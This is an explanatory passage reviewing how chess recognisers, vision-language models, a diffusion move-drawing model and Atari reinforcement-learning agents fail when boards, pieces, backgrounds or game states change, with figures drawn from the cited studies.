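Varying the board's border in training helped the network that finds the board's corners, but not the separate piece finder. In *ChessSight corner heatmap (Swin-T)*, tchauffi compares versions of the corner network trained with and without this variation. Varying the border cut the average error on ChessReD from 0.235 to 0.128 of a square's width. The version trained without variation had probably learned to rely on the border's tone. Light borders made the piece finder worse, so tchauffi kept the borders dark in that part's training data.

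A network trained on renders can also learn the renders' flaws. When tchauffi enlarged the 640-pixel training images to 896 pixels, the piece finder almost stopped detecting small pieces in real photographs, scoring 0.04 out of 1 on them, compared with 0.43 for the released version. According to tchauffi, the enlarged renders had a blur that real photographs lack, and the network had learned to rely on it.

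The set in ChessReD is also a fairly easy test, because it is new but probably in a familiar style. Club sets normally follow the Staunton pattern, the standard tournament design, as does one of ChessSight's two training sets. tchauffi warns that the corner finder fails more often on outdoor sets, ornate pieces and strongly coloured squares, but gives no figures. None of these tests measures how well a recogniser handles a set carved as cartoon characters.

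A recogniser with video of a game from the start may not need to identify the pieces by their appearance. VICE, Zhu and colleagues' system for tournament video, compares frames from before and after a move to find the squares that changed. It begins with the known starting position, so it can keep track of which piece is which from the moves alone.

Zhu and colleagues trained VICE on three of their four games and tested it on the fourth, using each game once as the test. The best version identified 75% of the moves from camera angles absent from its training data, although in one game they had to correct for a board it had turned the wrong way round. Converting the frames to greyscale helped a great deal, raising the share of correct moves in one game from 35% to 72%. With this way of following a game, a mistake about one move carries over into every later position until someone corrects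 it.

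## General image and language models reading a chessboard

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture of a chessboard, although its developers did not build it for chess. The test that revealed Chesscog's weakness used pieces that were certainly not in its training data. That test is hard to repeat with a vision-language model because outsiders can rarely tell which chess sets the model was trained on. Researchers have instead changed the position on an ordinary-looking board, or supplied the same position as a picture and as text, and compared the answers.

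### One piece changed in the starting position

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, drew the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) with one piece changed in each image. They either removed the piece or replaced it with a different one of the same colour, such as a bishop on a knight's square. They made both changes on each of 12 squares per game and drew every board at three sizes, which gave 144 images.

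When a piece was missing, the models had to say how many pieces were on the board. Both games start with 32, so the right answer was 31. When a piece had been swapped, the models had to say how many pieces of the added type were on the board. For example, if a bishop has replaced a knight, the right answer is three bishops, but a model that relies on the usual setup will answer two. Each question came in two wordings, so every model got 144 questions per game.

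| Model | Correct on chess | Correct on xiangqi | Correct on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 55.56% | 32.64% | 44.10% |
| o3 | 56.94% | 28.47% | 42.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.36% | 36.11% | 26.74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.64% | 10.42% | 9.03% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.81% | 5.56% | 8.68% |

The top three models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which Vo and colleagues credit for their higher scores. All three still got most of the questions wrong across the two games.

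This failure is almost the reverse of Chesscog's, which involved unfamiliar pieces. Here the pieces had their usual shapes, and 31 of the 32 starting squares looked as they normally do. The shortcut is the resemblance to the starting position, because nearly every picture that looks like this one does show 32 pieces.

All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. This shows that they recognised the games, but not that they counted anything, since a model could answer "32" from memory and be right about the normal board.

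### Remembered answers or miscounted pieces

The low scores alone don't prove that the models answered from memory, because a model that miscounts 31 small pieces by one may also answer 32. Vo and colleagues have better evidence, but much of it pools the chess and xiangqi pieces with six other subjects, including altered logos, altered flags and animals with an extra leg.

They also asked a yes-or-no question that needs no counting, such as whether the picture shows the chess starting position. The right answer for an altered image was always no. Across all the image subjects, the models got 25.11% of these right, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Miscounting can't explain that result, but the models may have failed to notice the change.

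Across the seven subjects, 75.70% of answers to the counting questions were correct for the normal version of the subject. When Vo and colleagues removed or greatly altered the background, so that the subject was harder to recognise, this share fell to 35.12% and accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. Telling the models not to make assumptions from prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.87 points.

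The most convincing evidence about boards comes from a separate task, in which Vo and colleagues added or removed a row or column on chess, xiangqi, Go and sudoku boards and asked models to count the rows or columns. The five models averaged 2.26% accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none of its 48 chess questions right. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had counted rows and columns correctly 74.26% of the time on an earlier test with plain grids. The two tests used different grids, but a gap that large is hard to explain by poor counting. The altered boards were also readable, since two versions of Molmo, a model trained explicitly to count, scored 53.57% and 60.71% on them.

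Vo and colleagues traced roughly where one smaller model lost the information. A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write the answer. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's numbers to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model scored 49.71% because it answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. The encoder's numbers therefore contained information about the extra leg that the language model didn't use. They ran this test on animals and plain rectangles but not on chessboards, where the pieces are smaller and an encoder might miss more.

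GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025, did far better on the altered starting positions. It answered 84.72% of the questions correctly, almost twice the best earlier score. It remained weak elsewhere, with an average of 30.72% over the seven subjects, so its developers had not removed the general habit of giving the familiar answer. (The paper also lists 18.15% for GPT-5 on board sizes. That is probably a copying error, because it matches the score for another task and no whole number of right answers out of 168 gives it.)

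### The same position as a diagram and as FEN

A model that does badly on a chess picture may be misreading the picture or reasoning poorly about the chess. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by asking the same questions with a board diagram and with the position written as text in FEN notation. A standard program drew each diagram from the FEN, so both versions described the same position.

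Their benchmark has four chess tasks with 200 questions each. One asks which piece is making a fork, meaning that it attacks two or more enemy pieces at once. Another asks which of the listed moves is legal. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They tested 21 models, including these six:

| Model | FEN only | Diagram only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
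| GPT-5-mini | 77.6% | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.6% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.5% | 38.9% | 38.6% |

More than half of the 21 models answered chess questions better from a diagram than from FEN, though often by only a few points. All five Claude models did better with FEN. With 800 questions, a difference as small as GPT-5's could easily be chance, but Claude Opus 4.1's drop of almost nine points with the diagram is probably real. Images were a much greater handicap in other subjects. In music, for example, GPT-5 answered 80.6% of the questions correctly from a text notation and only 34.3% from sheet music.

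Part of the reason may be that FEN is awkward for a language model. These models split text into chunks called tokens, and two neighbouring white pawns, written "PP", often become a single token. Tang and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-72B read each piece as a separate token, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the cleaner input helped but that its unfamiliarity hurt about as much, since the model had learned chess from text in which "PP" was one token.

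Similar scores with the two inputs don't mean that a model treats them alike. Suppose its accuracy is p with text and q with pictures, its errors in the two are unrelated, and its wrong answers fall evenly on the three wrong options. The two answers will then match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

Across all four subjects, GPT-5 scored 80.4% with text and 63.2% with pictures. If its errors in the two formats were unrelated, its text and picture answers would match about 53% of the time. The highest match rate possible with those scores is about 83%. The actual rate was 62.7%, closer to 53% than to 83%. Tang and colleagues do not give a separate rate for chess, but they conclude that none of the models has a shared understanding of a problem across text and pictures.

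Tang and colleagues also changed how the boards looked, though only for about two models in the Qwen2.5 family. Converting the chess diagrams to black and white shifted accuracy by at most 3.1 points, and changing the resolution shifted it by at most 1.6. They take this as a sign that the models respond to the position and not to superficial features of the image. However, the test is mild, because a bishop keeps its outline in black and white, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model already scored so close to chance that it had little accuracy to lose.

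### Following a game through pictures of the moves

Newer models have largely overcome another weakness with chess images. In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney (2026) gave models the starting position in FEN, followed by ten moves, and asked for the FEN of the final position. They presented the moves either as text, such as "e2e4", or as images they had designed to be as easy to read as possible.

Ten moves leave most of the board unchanged, so a program that repeated the starting position would get 74.9% of the squares right. Without a reasoning step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.1% when the moves were text but only 70.2% when they were images, which is worse than repeating the starting position. With images, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 99.5% and GPT-5.2 reached 99.3%, so both averaged less than half a wrong square per board. GPT-5.2 did slightly better with images than with text.

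These figures are close to the 99.32% that ChessSight scored on photographs, but the task was visually far easier. The models received the starting position as text and only had to work out which squares each move connected, so they never had to identify pieces by their shape.

The failures of early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how well general models now read an ordinary diagram. GPT-5 had already overcome most of the trouble with altered starting positions, and the models that Cohen and Mooney tested a little later could follow a game through images almost perfectly. Newer models have since replaced all of these. But Vo, Tang, Cohen and their colleagues all used conventional drawings of the pieces, so their results don't show how well a current model would read a board of cartoon characters.

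### An image generator that draws its move

The models described so far answer in text. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a general image generator to play chess by editing a picture of the board. The generator is a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-Image-2.1, a model for generating and editing images, on pairs of pictures. The first picture in each pair shows a position from a puzzle on the chess site Lichess. The second shows the same board with the best move marked, the piece's starting square in blue and its destination in red. A short text prompt states whose turn it is and how to mark the move. The model receives no FEN (the standard text notation for a position), no names for the pieces and no rules, so it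 has to learn from examples that, for instance, the piece with a notched head (the bishop) moves diagonally.

A simple program then compares the output with the original picture and takes the square with the strongest blue tint and the square with the strongest red tint as the move. The program contains no chess rules either, and an illegal move counts as a failure. After training on three million puzzles, the model drew a legal move 97.0% of the time.

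The model found the best move in 56.0% of 10,000 new puzzles, which came from different games than the training puzzles, compared with 5.5% for a random legal move. It is far weaker than a chess engine, though beating engines was not the aim. Lichess counts a puzzle as solved only if every move is right, and by that standard the model's best single readout solved 38.3% overall and 3.8% of the hardest group.

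The 56.0% comes from running all 20 denoising steps. Stopping after the first step raises it to 62.5%, for a reason that follows from how the model trains. Training minimises the squared error between the model's output and the correct picture. At the first step the input is pure noise and contains no hint of the answer, so the output with the smallest expected error is an average of the possible pictures:

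first output = Σ π(m) · I(m), summed over the moves m

Here I(m) is the picture with move m marked, and π(m) is the probability the model gives that move. Several moves appear at once, each tinted in proportion to its probability, and the program picks the one with the strongest tint. The remaining steps settle on one move roughly at random, weighted by the same probabilities.

Suppose the model gives three moves accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The move with the strongest mark is then right half the time. A full run picks each move with the probability the model gives it, so it is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The 56.0% figure therefore understates how much the model has learned about good moves.

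### Copying compared with reading the position

Three million puzzles might cover enough positions for the model to succeed by matching each new position to a similar one from training. To test this, Razlighi and colleagues built a program that finds the training position with the same side to move and the fewest differing squares, then plays the move that was correct there.

| Test puzzles | Image model | Copying the nearest position |
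|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 56.0% | 18.6% |
| At most 4 squares differ from the nearest training position (763 puzzles) | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| 13 to 16 squares differ (1,757 puzzles) | 50.4% | 8.7% |

Copying works quite well on positions that have a near-duplicate and hardly at all on those that don't. The image model's score is only about 11 points lower on the second group. A better copying method, which takes the most common move among the 16 nearest positions, still scores only 27.0% overall.

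Razlighi and colleagues also transformed 2,000 of the puzzles in ways that shouldn't matter. The colour flip swaps the colours of all the pieces and turns the board upside down, so White's attack up the board becomes the same attack by Black down the board. This raised the model's accuracy by 1.2 points, which is small enough to be noise. Mirroring the position from left to right lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. The model therefore applies almost everything it has learned to both colours and both sides of the board.

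In the hardest test, the researchers removed one piece other than a king, or moved it to an empty neighbouring square, without changing the two squares of the original move. Stockfish then determined whether that move was still best. When it was, the model kept its move 82.3% of the time. When another move had become clearly best, the model kept its old move in 35.3% of cases and found the new one in 39.5%. The copying program kept its move at nearly the same rate in both situations, 36.2% and 32.1%, and found the new best move in 6.7% of cases.

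In one example, Razlighi and colleagues changed the model's move by altering one of the board's 64 squares. In the original puzzle, the model correctly sacrifices a rook to force mate in three. They added a white bishop on c3, which guards h8 and lets the white queen give mate there at once. The model switched to that move. When they removed pieces one at a time, the model's confidence dropped most when they took away the new bishop or the black pawn that blocks the king's escape, both of which are necessary for the mate.

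The image model still plays the old move in about a third of the positions where it should change, but these results are good evidence that it bases its moves on which pieces are where. In the tests with altered starting positions, by contrast, changing one piece made no difference to most of the older vision-language models' answers. Training explains much of this difference. The image model had three million examples in which the right move depended on details of the position, whereas a general model has seen the standard starting position very often and almost never with a piece missing.

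### Training on pictures compared with training on FEN

Razlighi and colleagues also fine-tuned two models that answer in text, both on the same one million puzzles. Qwen3-VL-8B received the board as a picture and found 42.0% of the best moves. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model of similar size, received it as FEN and found 40.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so the two models performed about equally well.

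Neither figure is directly comparable with the 56.0% above, which comes from three times as many puzzles. With one million puzzles, the image generator scored 39.9% using all its steps and 45.5% using the best number of steps. With three million, the FEN model reached 52.0%.

Before fine-tuning, the vision-language models did very poorly at this task. A larger version, Qwen3-VL-32B, found the best move 0.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for random legal moves, presumably because most of its answers were illegal. A model that starts with almost no useful skill at playing from a picture can therefore, after enough examples, do as well as one that reads the position from text.

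The form of the answer affected accuracy much more than the form of the input. In another comparison, Razlighi and colleagues trained classifiers on the features of DINOv2, the image network behind the ChessQueries recogniser. A classifier that treated all 4,096 pairs of squares as unrelated labels found 50.0% of the best moves after eight passes through the million puzzles. Changing only the output, so that it scored each move from the features of its two squares, raised accuracy to 78.5%, far above the image generator's. Razlighi and colleagues acknowledge that they favour drawing the move because the same method works for Go, billiards and finding a path, not because it is the best way to play chess.

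### Pieces drawn in another style

The near-tie between pictures and FEN depends on how uniform the pictures are. Razlighi and colleagues drew every board from White's side, at 256 × 256 pixels, in a single style. Each of the 12 kinds of piece can stand on a light or a dark square, and an empty square can also be light or dark, so a square can look only 26 different ways (12 × 2 + 2). A short program could read the whole position by comparing each square with 26 stored images. The pictures are therefore little more than another notation, and they have none of the variation in angle, light and shape that made recognisers fail on photographs.

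None of the tests in the paper or its supplement changes how the pieces are drawn, so it is unknown whether the model could play with another chess set. The positions the paper describes as far from training are unusual arrangements of the same pieces, and the colour flip and mirror test also reuse those pieces.

Qwen-Image could plausibly succeed or fail when the pieces are drawn in a new style. It learned from a wide range of images before it learned any chess, so it may well represent two different drawings of a bishop in a similar way. But training on the three million puzzles did not reward it for doing so, and it may have learned shortcuts that work only for the one style used in those puzzles.

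The supplement includes one test with an unfamiliar layout, in a path-finding task. Each map had two corridors, one of which was blocked by a wall partway along, and the model had to choose the correct one. Classifiers built on DINOv2 solved every map with the layout they had trained on, but when the corridors met at a right angle instead, their accuracy fell to 58.0% or lower, where guessing gives 50%. A video version of the diffusion model, which drew the whole route, fell only from 98.4% to 94.0%. Razlighi and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned a shortcut specific to the original layout. The result is encouraging for models that draw their answers, but the walls and floors looked the same as in training, so it provides little evidence about how these models would handle new pieces.

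Anyone with the model could test this directly by redrawing the same 10,000 puzzles in each of the many piece designs that chess websites offer. The right moves would stay the same, so any fall from 56.0% would be due to the drawings alone. The share of legal moves would also help show whether the model was misreading the pieces or choosing worse moves. A model that mistook a bishop for a knight would move it in an L-shape, which is illegal, whereas a model that identified the pieces correctly but chose worse moves would still draw legal ones nearly 97% of the time.

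## Breakout with a changed background

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. Each brick hit disappears and scores between 1 and 7 points, and the whole wall is worth 432. The player loses a life whenever the ball gets past the paddle. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent that played from the screen's pixels and could score over 400 points, then drew a few extra shapes on the black background. The agent never scored more than 3 points on the altered screens.

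### From screen to joystick

A typical pixel agent for Atari games receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84×84 pixels and usually in greyscale. A single frame shows where the ball is, and the sequence also shows which way it is moving. The input is 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Convolutional layers reduce these to a smaller set of features, from which later layers compute one number for each joystick action.

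In a deep Q-network (DQN), that number is an action value, an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes the action now and plays well afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Training compares each estimate with what happened one step later and tries to shrink the squared difference:

( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

Here s is the current stack of frames, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next stack. The maximum is taken over the possible next actions a′. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts as much as 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of a point now, so the network can learn to value a good paddle position well before the ball reaches a brick.

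Actor-critic agents instead output a probability for each action and an estimate of how much reward the agent will get from the current screen onward. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it led to less. Gamrian and Goldberg used an actor-critic method called A3C, with 32 copies of the agent playing at once. Their network received one 80×80 frame at a time and tracked the ball's motion with an LSTM, a layer that keeps information from earlier frames.

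The agent took 43 million frames to reach a score of 302, and the background was black in every frame. The ball was almost the only thing that appeared in the open space below the bricks, so training gave the network no reason to learn that a bright patch there could be decoration.

### Four changes that leave the rules alone

Gamrian and Goldberg made four altered versions of the game:

- A rectangle the size of a brick stays in one place on the background.
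- A square jumps between three places, moving every 1,000 steps.
- Green lines of different sizes cross the background.
- Diagonal lines fill the left side of the screen.

None of these shapes affects the ball, the bricks or the score, and a person who could play the original would hardly need to adjust. In one set of test games, the agent scored 2 points with the green lines and none with the other three changes. One of those three, the rectangle, altered just 24 pixels, less than half a percent of the frame.

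Gamrian and Goldberg noticed that the trained agent tended to aim at the right-hand corner, where it could dig a tunnel and send the ball above the wall. They suspect that the rectangle, which was on that side, interfered with this strategy. That might explain a mediocre score, but an agent that just couldn't dig the tunnel should still hit some bricks. A score of zero suggests that it could no longer return the ball at all.

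### Fine-tuning compared with starting again

Fine-tuning on two photographs was enough to repair Chesscog, the chess recogniser. Gamrian and Goldberg tried four kinds of fine-tuning on each altered game and compared them with training a new network. The four kinds differ in which weights they copy from the old agent and which they freeze (keep fixed during training).

| Scheme | First three convolutional layers | Fourth convolutional layer and LSTM | Output layers |
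|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | New | New | New |
| Full fine-tuning | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Random output | Copied | Copied | New |
| Partial fine-tuning | Copied and frozen | Copied | Copied |
| Partial random | Copied and frozen | New | New |

Every run lasted 60 million frames. Gamrian and Goldberg present the results as learning curves, without a frame count for each scheme, but the curves show that fine-tuning took at least as many frames as training from scratch, and sometimes more, even when the change was a small rectangle.

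One likely reason for the difference from Chesscog is the kind of feedback. Chesscog was given the right answer for every square, whereas a game-playing agent learns only from the rewards it earns, and this one was earning almost none. A new network also earns little at first, but it tries actions mostly at random, while a trained one may keep repeating the same wrong moves. Another possible reason is plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to adapt to new data. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys it as a common problem in this kind of training. Gamrian and Goldberg blame overfitting, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

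Fine-tuning sometimes works in Atari games. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) moved DQN agents between the alternative modes built into the original games. One Breakout mode hides the bricks until the ball hits them. An agent trained on the normal game scored 43.4 in this mode, compared with 67.6 for one trained on it from scratch. Farebrother and colleagues also added regularisation, which discourages large weights or reliance on a few units, to the original training. This produced networks that were much better starting points for fine-tuning.

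The learning method may matter too. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained agents on Breakout, Pong or Space Invaders, then moved them to another of the three games. Over the first 20 million steps in the new game, the earlier training mostly helped DQN, but it either made no difference to PPO, an actor-critic method, or slowed its learning. This fits the failure of fine-tuning with A3C, another actor-critic method, although the study had only three runs per condition and changed the whole game, not just its background.

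### Redrawing the new game as the old one

Gamrian and Goldberg's remedy was to leave the agent alone and change the pictures it received. It has three steps:

1. An untrained agent plays both the original and the altered game while a program saves the frames. This gave 40,000 images for the rectangle and 100,000 for each of the other changes.
2. An image-translation network learns from these frames to redraw the altered game in the style of the original.
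3. During play, the network redraws each new frame, the old agent chooses an action from the redrawn version, and the program carries out that action in the altered game.

The second step is difficult because the saved frames don't come in matching pairs, with the same ball position and missing bricks in both the original and altered versions. The translation method, UNIT, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator network cannot tell from real ones. That alone would let the generator draw any convincing Breakout screen, even one showing a different game state from the altered frame. UNIT therefore trains a second generator to translate back. If G₁ turns an altered frame t into an original-style frame and G₂ does the reverse, training pushes G₂(G₁(t)) towards t. If G₁ lost the ball, G₂ would find it harder to recover t. The two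 generators also share some layers, which suits games that look nearly alike.

Gamrian and Goldberg compared UNIT with CycleGAN, a similar method without the shared layers:

| Change | No translation | UNIT | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 0 | 399 | 26 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 | 360 |
| Green lines | 2 | 314 | 273 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 | 253 |

With UNIT, the old agent scored about as well as it had on the original screen. It reached these scores after the translator had trained on 333,000 to 384,000 frames, roughly a hundredth of the 43 million the agent had needed for its own training.

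Both the scores and the savings in frames are somewhat overstated. Gamrian and Goldberg ran the agent after every 1,000 steps of the translator's training, up to 500,000, and reported the highest score, so each figure is the best of about 500 tests. The frame counts also appear to leave out the frames from those tests. Without hundreds of trial games, a user would find it harder to know when to stop training the translator.

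The translator made mistakes that matter in Breakout. It often put back bricks that the ball had already destroyed, and it had trouble putting the ball in the right place, because the ball is tiny and rarely in the same spot twice. The green lines sometimes covered the ball, and the translator then erased both. CycleGAN's worst result came on the rectangle, the smallest change of the four.

Translation worked less well between levels of Road Fighter, a driving game in which the road itself changes. Gamrian and Goldberg used the agent's imperfect play on translated frames as demonstrations, then trained the agent further by combining imitation of the best games with reinforcement learning.

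### Perception or policy

The repair translated the screen into the kind the agent had trained on and left every weight in the agent unchanged, so the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, was still good enough to play Breakout. The agent had failed because it couldn't extract the features its policy depends on from the unfamiliar picture. Its recovery doesn't show that it had any general idea of a ball or a paddle, because an agent that had only learned good responses to familiar screens would have recovered just as well.

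Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, located this kind of failure more precisely by splitting trained networks in two. They treated the convolutional layers as an encoder, which processes the image, and the remaining layers as a controller, which chooses the action. In a car-racing game, they joined a controller trained on a green background to an encoder trained on a red one. They also fitted a simple linear map between the two networks' features, using matching frames in both colours, because separately trained networks represent the same scene with different numbers.

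The combined agent averaged 859 points on the red background, about as many as an agent trained entirely on that background. Without the map, it averaged 157. The controller had never trained on the red background and needed no further training to play on it, which is good evidence that a learned way of choosing actions can still work after a change of colour. The method worked much less well in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where Ricciardi and colleagues think that even a small mismatch in the features can cause a crash. It also takes a lot of work, because someone must first train an encoder on the new background.

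### Later tests of purely visual changes

More recent experiments show that the drop in performance depends on which part of the screen changes and on how the agent learned. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recoloured the bricks in Breakout and tested ten agents for each of four learning methods. DQN and a variant, QR-DQN, lost nearly all their points, while PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C, played as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks did not harm the performance of any of the four methods.

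Beylier and colleagues partly explained this by estimating how much each part of the image contributed to the network's output. Bricks accounted for about 60% of the contribution in the two DQN methods and about 20% in the other two. A2C's success here doesn't contradict A3C's failure, because Gamrian and Goldberg drew on the background, including the space the ball crosses, and did not change the bricks.

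Changing the ball and paddle does much more harm. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, made both slightly redder using HackAtari, a tool for modifying Atari games. DQN's score fell from 177 to 14 and PPO's from 290 to 52. Making all the bricks red did little harm, and DQN's score rose to 277. This conflicts with the collapse Beylier and colleagues found, but the choice of colour may explain the difference, since the normal wall already has a red row.

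Blüml and colleagues then trained PPO on simplified images. An object detector finds the objects, and a program removes everything else:

| What PPO receives | Normal Breakout | Redder paddle and ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey frames | 290 | 52 |
| Objects as drawn, background removed | 324 | 171 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 360 | 349 |
| A separate plane of boxes for each kind of object | 380 | 374 |

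The last format closely resembles AlphaZero's input, which has one plane for each kind of piece. Both work because they leave out colour. Recolouring an object doesn't change its box as long as the detector still finds the object. Removing only the background helped less because the agent still received the ball and paddle in their new shade.

Even a plain new background can hurt an agent's performance. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a simple platform game whose visual features they could change one at a time without affecting the rules. They trained PPO agents in one setting and tested them in another, with ten runs for each of 34 pairs. Changing the background from black to purple cut the success rate by 92%. Averaged over ten kinds of background change, the success rate fell from 90% to 42%. A player who holds down "right" and "jump" without looking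 at the screen succeeds 59% of the time, and the trained agents often did worse than that.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried data augmentation. Randomly changing the colours helped in seven of the eight hardest cases, though large gaps remained. Random cropping and resizing, however, stopped the agent from learning the game, probably because it needs exact screen positions to time its jumps.

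### Changing the state of Amidar

A screen can also be unfamiliar because the game is in a new state. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists appearance, state, physics and goals as separate sources of distribution shift. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied changes of state in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments, earns points the first time they cover each one, and must avoid five enemies.

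Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, which let them alter a single fact about the starting position while drawing everything in the usual style. Their agent was an improved DQN that received four grey frames, and in training it had always started from the same position. They tested it with five changes. To check that good play was still possible, they also trained a new agent on each one:

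| Change at the start | New agent's score, as a share of the original agent's normal score |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| Player placed somewhere else | 90% |

The original agent did worst when segments were already filled in or the player started elsewhere. It mostly stood still, and often died before completing a segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this left less of the level to complete. The new agents' scores show that the failure was avoidable in both cases. The 14% for removing enemies is harder to interpret. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the figure may only mean that training went badly.

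More varied training experience helped the most. Agents that took 50 random actions at the start of every game in training earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent across the altered starts.

Amidar agents can also fail when only the appearance changes. When Blüml and colleagues replaced the player's figure with a paint roller, PPO's score fell from 565 to 150, although turning the enemies into pigs made almost no difference. Image translation could in principle fix the paint roller problem by drawing the old figure in its place. It could not safely be used when the player starts somewhere new, because redrawing the screen as a familiar one would show the player at the usual start, and the agent would choose its moves for the wrong position.

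## Pong and other Atari games made easier

Pong, Atari's version of table tennis, has three moving objects: the player's paddle, a computer opponent's paddle and the ball. Missing the ball gives the other side a point, and the first to 21 wins. Agents trained on screen pixels learn to win by wide margins. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that these agents win partly by tracking the opponent instead of the ball, and that they can no longer play if the opponent becomes invisible.

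### The opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball

The opponent in Pong is programmed to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that moves its paddle to the opponent's height therefore ends up almost exactly level with the ball, so training does little to make it follow the ball itself. The opponent may even be easier to track, because the ball flickers on the screen.

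They found this shortcut with object-centric agents called SCoBots, which receive a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. A SCoBot calculates relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In the Pong position they examined, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

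Pixel agents have no such tree to inspect, so Delfosse and colleagues changed the game instead. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both the SCoBots and the pixel agents dropped to about the level of random play.

For the pixel agents, this test has the same weakness as the Breakout tests with a changed background, since a missing paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar. Another version, Lazy Enemy, avoids this by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball until the player hits it. Every object looks normal, and only the opponent's movement relative to the ball changes. Pixel agents mostly failed here too. An even more direct test would be to check whether the agent's paddle settles at the height of the motionless opponent.

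### Why importance maps missed the shortcut

Researchers often inspect agents that take pixels as input with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. The maps for Pong highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent playing sensibly.

Such a map shows that the ball matters to the network, but not how the network uses it. For example, the ball's horizontal position might affect when the agent moves, while the opponent's paddle determines where it moves. An agent that used the ball for both could produce much the same map. Similar measurements helped Beylier and colleagues with Breakout because they wanted to know how much each agent depended on the bricks. In Pong, the objects all seemed relevant, and the agent's mistake was in how it combined them.

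Delfosse and colleagues easily repaired the SCoBots by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agents. The new agents scored an average of 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as agents that received the full list (17.2), and they could also play against an invisible opponent. They won with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. It sped up early learning as well, because an untrained agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200. Both fixes required someone to know already which cue was the wrong one.

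### Editing a game's memory

The source code of Atari games is not public, so researchers can't directly rewrite a game's rules. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the numbers in the game's working memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black.

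Some changes take more investigation. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in memory cells 21 and 50, but only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step. To create Lazy Enemy, the program keeps restoring the opponent's previous height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. By the following year, there were more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used 32 of these variations, covering 17 games, for a much larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They wanted variations that made the game easier or left its difficulty unchanged, so that added difficulty couldn't explain a lower score. Farebrother and colleagues had already found that DQN agents did badly in alternative game modes, but some of those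 modes were harder.

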